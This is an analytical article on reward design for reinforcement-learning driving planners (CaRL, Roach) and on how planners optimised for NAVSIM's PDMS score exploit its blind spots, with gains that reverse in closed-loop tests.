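If episode reward misleads because it measures something other than the task, an obvious remedy is to train the agent on the task measure itself. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) does this in CARLA. Its agent, also called CaRL, earns reward only by completing more of its route, and infractions either reduce that reward or end the episode. The paper compares the agent with Roach, a 2021 planner whose reward adds up several terms. Both learn with PPO and receive the true positions of other road users from the simulator, so the comparison does not test perception.

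### What went wrong with the Roach reward

Roach's reward measures, at every step, how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and heading set by hand-written driving rules. This design, which dates from 2020, became the usual one for the strongest reinforcement learning planners in CARLA. It gives an untrained agent plenty of feedback, but it also rewards the agent for following the rules when they are wrong. For example, the rules choose where the car must change lanes, and a training episode ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. Roach agents therefore sometimes stop on a highway to wait for a gap, or change lanes into another car.

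After about 2 million samples (steps of driving experience), an agent had learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays still through a green light soon receives the full reward again.

Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives 1 point for each second at the desired speed, which is zero when the light is red. In 350 seconds, a car that never moves gets 300 points. A car that always drives at the desired speed gets 350 if it doesn't crash, but less than 300 if it crashes in the first 300 seconds, as an agent early in training almost certainly will.

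Many training runs eventually got past this. But Jaeger and colleagues show a fully trained agent that slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. They presume that slowing down made the agent more likely to meet the next red light.

### The reward term by term

CaRL's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_j p_{t,j} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. The training routes are 1 km long, so ten metres of progress is worth one point. The soft factors $p_{t,j}$ are 1 when the car drives properly and lower when it doesn't:

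| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the lane centre, outside junctions | 1 at the centre, falling to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | 1 at the limit, falling to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| Forecast collision within one second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | between 1 and 0.5 for the next 500 steps, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds |

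The episode ends when the agent commits a major infraction, which means colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or staying below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. $T$, which earlier stood for the number of steps, is here a terminal penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues keep this penalty small so that an untrained agent still gains reward by trying to drive. Ten metres of unpenalized progress offsets the penalty for a crash.

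The reward still includes a factor for lane centering. Agents trained without it learned to drive but ignored the lanes. Unlike in Roach, this factor multiplies progress, so a car parked in the exact centre of its lane earns $0 \times 1 = 0$.

The total reward for an episode is at most 100 points, because a car can complete at most 100% of a route. A car receives no reward while it waits at a green light, and a longer episode does not raise the limit. The total does not favour a fast drive over a slow one, so Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to encourage faster driving.

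On the invented track from earlier, this kind of reward removes agent B's advantage. If each agent's average soft factor equals its share of the centering bonus, B comes last with $30 \times 0.95 = 28.5$ points. A earns $100 \times 0.6 = 60$, but C, which crashes after 900 metres, comes first with $90 \times 0.8 - 1 = 71$ because it kept closer to the centre than A. Without the soft factor, A earns 100, C 89 and B 30, the same order as by sectors. A comparison should therefore leave out the soft factors, as well as the centering bonus.

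### How well the reward matches the driving score

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the drive that maximizes it also maximizes the driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. A car that finishes the route cleanly gets 100 on both measures. The two can differ a lot on imperfect drives, because a collision ends a training episode while the Leaderboard lets the car continue. This table uses the Leaderboard 2.0 formula and assumes that all soft factors are 1.

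| Drive | Training reward | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes cleanly | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for good halfway | 50 | 50 |
| Hits a vehicle after 10% of the route, finishes if allowed to | 9 | 60 |
| Hits a vehicle after 90% of the route, finishes if allowed to | 89 | 60 |

The reward also fails the preference test from Knox and colleagues. A crash halfway along the route earns 49 points and staying parked earns 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher, as do seven of the nine rewards in their survey. A crash at 95% of the route (94 points) also earns more than a clean stop at 90%.

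As with those older rewards, the main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route. Discounting limits how much of that loss the agent counts. CaRL drives at 16.4 km/h on average, which earns about 0.046 points per step on a 1 km route. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, all future driving is worth only about 4.6 points. Over most of the route, an agent that crashes therefore loses about 5.6 points, including the terminal penalty. Near the end, the loss falls towards 1 point.

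The weakness became visible when the researchers moved the method to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Episodes there always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished has nothing left to earn. The planners drove aggressively for quick progress and paid less attention to avoiding collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this with a survival bonus:

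$$r_t^* = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, 150, and $s$ is 0.6, so 60 of the 100 available points are for lasting the full 15 seconds. A car that crashes halfway through both the route and the time earns $0.4 \times 49 + 30 = 49.6$ points, while a parked car that avoids trouble earns 60. The nuPlan version therefore passes the preference test that the CARLA version fails. A survival bonus also put agent B first on the invented track, but here the total is fixed and a car that finishes safely still earns the most.

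### The mini-batch experiment

PPO alternates between collecting driving experience and adjusting the network. Each adjustment averages the changes computed from a set of samples called a mini-batch. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on each reward with two mini-batch sizes, using five training seeds and evaluating each agent three times. The table shows mean driving scores and the standard deviation between seeds.

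| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The drop from 34 to 2 is far too large to be due to chance. With the larger mini-batch, the Roach agents stayed parked on many routes, which earned good rewards for position and heading and a poor one for speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more samples reduces the randomness that would otherwise help an agent escape a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that small changes only make worse.

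Fewer network adjustments may also have contributed to the Roach reward's poor result. CaRL enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of adjustments, while keeping the number of adjustments per round the same. With the same 10 million samples in total, the network gets only a quarter as many adjustments. Agents that were just starting to accelerate may have needed more training, and a longer run with the Roach reward would show whether they were stuck or learning slowly. CaRL's reward still worked with the same reduction, so it has an advantage in this setting either way.

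When each reward has the mini-batch size that suits it, CaRL leads by 38 to 34, which is weaker evidence that the simple reward is better. An approximate 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from −5 to 13 points.

### What 300 million samples added

The largest runs used 300 million samples, about 30 times as many as earlier work, and a mini-batch size of 16,384. Each took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. Over three seeds, the agents averaged a driving score of 64 ± 2 and completed 82 ± 1% of their routes. With 10 million samples and a mini-batch size of 1,024, the same design scored 31 ± 7 and completed 63 ± 8% of its routes.

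That baseline is lower than the 38 in the previous table because the researchers had given the agent a wider view of the road and showed it the planned route only inside junctions, so that it would choose its own lane elsewhere. In the small runs, this reduced vehicle collisions, but agents took more wrong turns and completion fell from 94% to 63%. Even the final agent completes less of the route than the earlier small version (82% against 94%), although its driving score is much higher (64 against 41). Ranking the two by completion alone would therefore favor the earlier version, which crashed more.

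The test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 hazardous situations. Jaeger and colleagues ran all the planners on it themselves.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 ± 2 | 82 ± 1% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 ± 2 | 96 ± 2% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 ± 14 | 77 ± 19% |
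| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 7 ± 1 | 39 ± 19% |

PDM-Lite gets information from the simulator that no car could get from its sensors, including which type of hazard is coming and how it is set up. It also has special rules for some types of hazard. Its nine-point lead is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule-based or a learned agent would drive better in an unfamiliar situation. PDM-Lite drives more slowly than CaRL, at 12.5 km/h, which may also help it avoid collisions.

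CaRL's lead of 42 points over Roach overstates the effect of the reward. The Roach entry uses its original training settings, and better settings alone raised it to 34 in the earlier experiment. CaRL also had 30 times the data and a wider view. The researchers scaled up only their own reward, so nobody knows how well Roach's would do with 300 million samples and small mini-batches. (The Think2Drive entry is a reconstruction, because its code is not public and the original paper leaves out important settings.)

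CaRL was trained on route completion, but it finishes less of its routes than PlanT, which never received a reward. CaRL's most common mistakes are missing highway exits and getting hit from behind by cars that run red lights. A missed exit can prevent it from completing the rest of the route, in training as well as in the test, so the reward discourages this mistake, but the agent hasn't learned to avoid it reliably.

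### The case for dense terms

A dense reward gives informative feedback at almost every step. CaRL's does too once the car is moving, but it never indicates what speed or position would be better. Roach's extra hints may make learning easier. The results with a mini-batch of 256 give this some support, since Roach scored 13 points more than CaRL, although even that gap is uncertain with five seeds. Earlier researchers had also found that simple rewards worked on empty roads but gave too little guidance in traffic. A group that can't run many simulators at once might reasonably prefer the extra hints.

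Jaeger and colleagues reply that hints from a rule-based planner limit the agent to roughly that planner's level of performance, and that a simple reward also works in traffic if the mini-batch is large enough. They acknowledge that their choice of PPO may matter, because it learns from sums of rewards over many steps. Algorithms such as SAC (soft actor-critic) rely more on step-by-step predictions and might learn less well from a reward with fewer hints.

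In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained SAC on recorded traffic scenes with three rewards, using three seeds for each. The first reward only subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second adds 0.2 for every step in which the car makes progress and a penalty for leaving the route. The third also rewards speed and comfort and penalises speeding.

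| Reward | Scenes without a failure | Distance relative to the human driver | Comfort | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 96.7% | 79% | 57% | 0.67 |
| With progress | 97.3% | 165% | 50% | 0.86 |
| With speed and comfort as well | 96.2% | 200% | 35% | 0.83 |

The middle reward has the highest overall score, though its lead over the third is small. SAC can evidently learn from a fairly simple reward, at least in nine-second scenes. The agents that earned 0.5 points for each comfortable step were the least comfortable, and Charraut and colleagues think the incentive to drive fast outweighed the comfort term.

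A dense reward performed better in one of CaRL's own comparisons. nuPlan's score sums progress, time-to-collision, speed compliance and comfort, then multiplies the result by penalties for serious faults. When Jaeger and colleagues used a reward that summed the same four terms with the same weights, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in reactive traffic. They also doubled the training data, so the reward may explain only part of the improvement.

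In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same reward made driving worse, because a parked car again collected points for safety and comfort. In nuPlan, a car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it has to drive at first, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. Whether an agent learns to stay parked therefore depends on the simulator as well as the reward.

### Self-play and results from 2026

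In self-play, copies of one agent control many cars in the same scene and learn from interacting with one another. The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* is even sparser than CaRL's, since a car receives none until it reaches its goal. Training still worked well with a mini-batch of 16,384. The scenes last nine seconds and the goals are close, so even a car driving at random sometimes reaches its goal, which would hardly ever happen on a route of a kilometre or more.

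Penalties can teach an untrained agent to stay still, and the paper gives a way to avoid this. If a collision removes the car without a penalty, a failed attempt earns zero and a lucky one earns something. CaRL's terminal penalty of 1 is close to this arrangement.

Dense rewards remain common. Khanzada and Kwon (2026) and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) both add lane-position terms to progress. On a CARLA test labelled NCd-Town02, *PlanRL* (2026) reports lower scores for CaRL than for Roach, 15 against 65 on one measure and 53 against 85 on another. The planners differ in more than their rewards, so these scores are weak evidence about the reward itself, but CaRL's lead on longest6 v2 may not carry over to other tests.

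In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) give the clearest counterexample to a general rule against dense rewards. They trained a self-play agent for 25 billion steps with a mini-batch of 32,768, twice the size of CaRL's largest. Their reward includes terms for lane centering, alignment, speed, comfort, elapsed time, collisions and arrival. The agent still learned to drive well enough to teach a second agent that uses cameras. On a photorealistic test, the second agent completed 50.1% of its routes on average, about the same as a version of the network trained on human driving (49.8%).

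The small weights probably explain why this agent did not learn to stay parked. With the highest centering and alignment weights used in training, a car parked perfectly in its lane for a 20-second episode would receive about 0.014 points from those two terms, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Under Roach's reward, a parked car could receive a substantial part of what a good driver received. Small dense terms can therefore be harmless with large mini-batches, but Rowe and colleagues did not train an agent without them, so their results don't show whether the terms helped. For evaluation in their own simulator, they drop the centering term and subtract the collision and off-road rates from the completion rate.

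## What happens when planners are optimised for a driving score

Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward to match CARLA's driving score. On NAVSIM, many developers instead train planners directly on the benchmark's own score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). It is named after a rule-based planner that used a similar formula to select among its own plans.

According to *NAVSIM* (2024), each planned path covers four seconds, and a simulated car follows it without any replanning. The score for the scene is

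$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road area and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, divided by the progress that the rule-based planner could safely make and capped at 1.
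- $TTC$ is 0 if the time-to-collision ever falls below a threshold and 1 otherwise.
- $C$ (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits.

A zero in either of the first two terms makes the whole score zero. A car that makes 80% of the reference progress and passes everything else scores 0.92. A car that safely stays put when it could have driven on loses only the progress term and scores 7/12, or 0.58. The benchmark averages the scores over all scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that multiplying the average components gives a different result. The same is true of CARLA's driving score.

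In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why planners are now trained on such scores. Most planners first learn to imitate recorded drivers, but a plan's distance from the human path does not show whether the plan brakes needlessly. A rule-based score can rate any plan, takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. It is also the score that researchers will report in their results. In *ReCogDrive* (2025), reinforcement learning with the simulator raised the planner's PDMS by 2.8 points to 89.6 out of 100.

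The planner in *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) stores every plan of its own that earns a perfect score in training, and learns to imitate those plans alongside the human one. It scores 94.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.9 without the stored plans and 94.8 for the human drivers. The human score is slightly inflated because NAVSIM's designers left out scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. The planner makes more progress than the human drivers (92.9 against 87.5) but has a lower time-to-collision score (96.4 against 100).

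### Behaviour that the score misses

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether higher scores still mean better driving after this kind of optimisation. The study compared versions of released planners from before and after optimisation, measuring behaviour that PDMS might miss. Unlike the highway-merge experiment, it did not use planners that had been deliberately set up to fail. It found that PDMS misses three kinds of things: behaviour that the formula omits, differences between values on the same side of a threshold, and motion that changes before the scorer measures it.

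PDMS does not score driving direction. To isolate the effect, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans with the same speeds, one following the route and the other shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres. They kept 42 pairs in which both plans passed the gates, made nearly equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted plans went 8.80 metres the wrong way on average, yet the mean score changed by only 0.000019. They would have lost 0.278 points on the 0-to-1 scale if PDMS had included direction with a weight of 5, and 0.797 if it had treated direction as a gate.

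Because comfort is scored against thresholds, a ride can become rougher without affecting the score. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed the comfort test, and one of its six checks cannot fail because the simulated car's lateral acceleration is always zero. Zhu and colleagues found a mild case in nuPlan, where reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's average peak jerk along the direction of travel from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Its overall score rose from 0.855 to 0.889, and its comfort score hardly changed. Both jerk values are well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so the extra roughness matters less than the comfort score's inability to reflect it.

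The third blind spot comes from the controller. NAVSIM scores the motion of a simplified simulated car rather than the plan itself. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard type of controller, steers the car along the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car's motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In another test, smoothing the plans of another planner, DiffusionDriveV2, removed at least 70% of the variation in its heading changes but changed the mean score by less than 0.01.

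A controller is meant to smooth a jagged plan, and Zhu and colleagues accept that this smoothing is not in itself a fault in the benchmark. It becomes a problem if someone treats the score as evidence about the plan, or runs the planner with a different controller.

### ReCogDrive and NoRD before and after

These are results for two planners on NAVSIM's standard test set, before and after reinforcement learning on PDMS. Both started from imitation.

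| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | After | NoRD before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Heading jitter in the plan (lower is better) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and driven path | 0.58 m | 0.89 m | 0.74 m | 0.75 m |

ReCogDrive-2B improved on some of what PDMS measures. On a harder set of scenes, its score for staying in the drivable area rose from 0.827 to 0.907. But it also kept to its lane less well, drove the wrong way slightly more often and produced much more erratic plans.

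NoRD improved on nearly everything, so optimising PDMS does not have to damage the behaviour it leaves out. However, NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. Even after training, it scored lower than ReCogDrive-2B had before training. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may prevent the strangest plans, but they have not tested it.

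### Progress that comes from passing the gates

NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.091, which suggests a planner that drives farther. In fact its plans became 0.66 metres shorter on average and slightly slower. The explanation is that a plan that fails either gate gets no credit for progress:

$$\text{average progress} = \text{share of plans that pass} \times \text{average progress of those plans}$$

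Before training, 81.7% of NoRD's plans passed the gates, and those plans had an average progress of 0.846. Multiplying the two gives 0.691. After training, 92.3% passed with an average progress of 0.847, which gives 0.782. Almost the entire gain came from passing the gates more often. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, raised both its pass rate, from 94.9% to 96.8%, and its average progress per passing plan, from 0.865 to 0.876.

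Any completion score that gives no credit after a safety failure can report an improvement in safety as an improvement in progress. Suppose a car passes the safety checks on 70% of routes and covers 90% of each of those, for an average completion of 63%. A revised version passes on 90% of routes but covers only 75% of each, for an average of 67.5%. Reported completion has risen because the car passes more often, although a typical clean run now ends farther from the destination.

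Rowe and colleagues describe the simulator HUGSIM, whose score is route completion multiplied by an average score for safety and comfort. The HUGSIM score is therefore as ambiguous as CARLA's driving score.

Reporting the pass rate and the progress per passing run separately solves most of this, but average progress per passing run can fall even when a planner improves. Suppose a planner passes eight scenes out of ten with progress of 0.9 in each, and after more training it also passes the two hardest scenes with progress of 0.5 in each. Its average over passing scenes falls from 0.9 to 0.82, although it did no worse in any scene. Comparing the two versions only on scenes that both pass avoids this problem.

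### Gains that reverse in closed-loop driving

Zhu and colleagues also tested the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images from the car's current position. The planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. They executed each planner's plans in two ways, with the same scenes, traffic and scoring. One uses the LQR controller and simplified car from NAVSIM. The other, called playback, puts the car exactly at the position planned for half a second later, at the planned speed.

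| Planner | LQR: before | After | Change | Playback: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 | 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 | 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 | 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 | 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 | 0.854 | +0.093 |

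(TOAD involves no further training. It searches for plans with a high predicted score while the car is driving, so "before" means without the search.)

The reversals are too large to be chance variation between scenes. For ReCogDrive-2B, the 95% interval runs from 0.165 to 0.273 for the gain and from −0.300 to −0.169 for the loss. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 out of 288 with playback, but fell from 66 to 27 with the LQR controller.

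Qwen-Drive's plans suggest how this happens. In an earlier playback run, 82.6% of the optimised planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the next plan typically raised the speed for that moment, by 2.2 m/s on average, so the car kept postponing its braking. In one scene it accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With the LQR controller, the upward revisions averaged 0.6 m/s. When the researchers had the car follow its first plan to the end, switching from LQR to playback changed the optimised planner's score by 0.005. The failure therefore seems to need repeated replanning, though the researchers do not claim that the speed revisions cause it.

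No real car can jump to its planned position and speed, so playback probably exaggerates the danger. But a real car's controller will also differ from NAVSIM's, so a gain that depends on the controller is hard to rely on. The test is also limited because its scenes come from cases where another planner had failed and last only four seconds, and because the other traffic does not react. (Earlier playback runs with reactive traffic gave a similar loss for ReCogDrive-2B, 0.248.) The intervals cover variation between scenes but not between training runs.

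### Predicting closed-loop results from NAVSIM

If PDMS predicted closed-loop driving well, developers could run much less simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDMS | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
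| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90. An older open-loop measure, distance from the human path, had no significant correlation with driving score in a separate set of seven planners. Among the components of PDMS, progress predicts the driving score best (0.83) and the collision term worst (0.45). Nearly all of these planners score between 98 and 99 on collisions, so the collision term barely distinguishes them.

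These correlations are imprecise because they come from eight planners. A rough 95% interval is 0.55 to 0.98 for PDMS and −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision term, so the ranking of the components could easily change with more data. Wang and colleagues note that driving scores can differ by about 5 points between runs of the same model.

The main exception is SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which they say incurs penalties for slowness. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive's scoring they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. It scores higher than both on collisions, road area and time-to-collision too, so no reweighting of these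 four components could reproduce the three planners' order on Bench2Drive.

Newer evidence points both ways. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, five planners tested under shared protocols came out in the same order on both benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues list three planners with results on both that had further training after imitation, and the order is nearly reversed:

| Planner | PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score |
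|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 |

Adding these three to the other eight would lower the correlation from 0.90 to about 0.63, although nobody has checked that each used the same configuration on both benchmarks. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial-style driver-assistance model, also concludes that near-human NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

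As with the proxy rewards discussed earlier, training a planner to raise its PDMS may not improve its closed-loop driving, even if the two are strongly correlated across planners. ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS went up, but whether its closed-loop driving improved depended on the controller.

### Extending the score

One remedy is to score more of the behaviour that matters. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the extended score used in NAVSIM's second version:

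$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The new gates check driving direction ($DDC$) and compliance with traffic lights ($TLC$). $LK$ checks lane keeping, $HC$ checks comfort over both the plan and the recorded motion before it, and $EC$ checks whether consecutive plans produce similar motion. A filter removes the penalty for a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

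Testing also has a second stage, in which the planner receives synthetic images from positions that a car might have reached after four seconds. The positions nearest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests recovery from small errors without a full closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. That comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and $EC$, so it is stronger evidence for the second stage than for the new terms.

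Zhu and colleagues' results also favour the second version. When they rescored ReCogDrive-2B's existing plans with EPDMS, its gain from training shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. Under the full two-stage test, NoRD gained 0.079, while the three planners whose gains reversed under playback (ReCogDrive-2B, ReCogDrive-8B and Qwen-Drive) showed no clear gain. ReCogDrive-2B's score changed by −0.008, with an interval that includes zero.

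Including a behaviour in the score can also keep it from getting worse during optimisation. When TOAD searched for a high PDMS on a set of hard scenes, the driving-direction score of its top-rated candidate fell from 0.94 to 0.91 within one round. A version of TOAD that included direction in its search objective kept the direction score at about 0.99 on the original scenes. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

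A low weight on $EC$ still allows trade-offs. Failing $EC$ lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress term. Xing and colleagues trained a separate version of Vault on EPDMS. It makes more progress than human drivers (92.1 against 87.4) but scores lower on $EC$ (76.2 against 90.1).

The extra rules can also introduce faults. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a blind planner, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. With one documented set of software versions, it scored 79.6 on EPDMS, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0. A numerical error had sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. The human reference failed the same way, so the filter excused almost every planner's violations. On a smaller set of scenes, replacing the faulty calculation put the blind planners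 last again.

Changes to the evaluator make results harder to compare. For the same driving, Vault's EPDMS is 88.3 with the original evaluator and 91.2 with the corrected one.

### Separate diagnostics and retesting

Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the component scores alongside the total score. Zhu and colleagues also recommend adding continuous measurements, such as peak jerk, and measuring both the plan and the executed motion. Wei and colleagues suggest routinely running a blind planner to check the scorer. These diagnostics take little extra work, and they revealed ReCogDrive's worse lane keeping and the source of NoRD's progress gain.

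Diagnostic measurements are less reliable as predictions of a planner's loss under playback. Qwen-Drive had the largest loss even though its driving direction barely changed with training, its heading jitter rose only from 0.48 to 0.55, and the simulated car followed its plans more closely than before. The peak acceleration in its plans did indicate a problem, rising from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², but a developer would have had to know in advance which of the many measurements to worry about.

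The case for retesting in closed loop is stronger, because that is how researchers found the largest failures. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests rose from 0.356 to 0.749 after further open-loop training. Closed-loop training then reduced it to 0.123, and the planner also passed through more of the test scenarios safely than at the start. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most further training of these planners still uses recorded situations, where this kind of failure cannot appear.

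A retest is most informative if it uses the controller planned for the real car and at least one other, to show how much the result depends on the controller. It should also include a measure that was not used in training or tuning, because planners can be optimised for closed-loop scores too, as happened when cars parked early in CARLA's competition.
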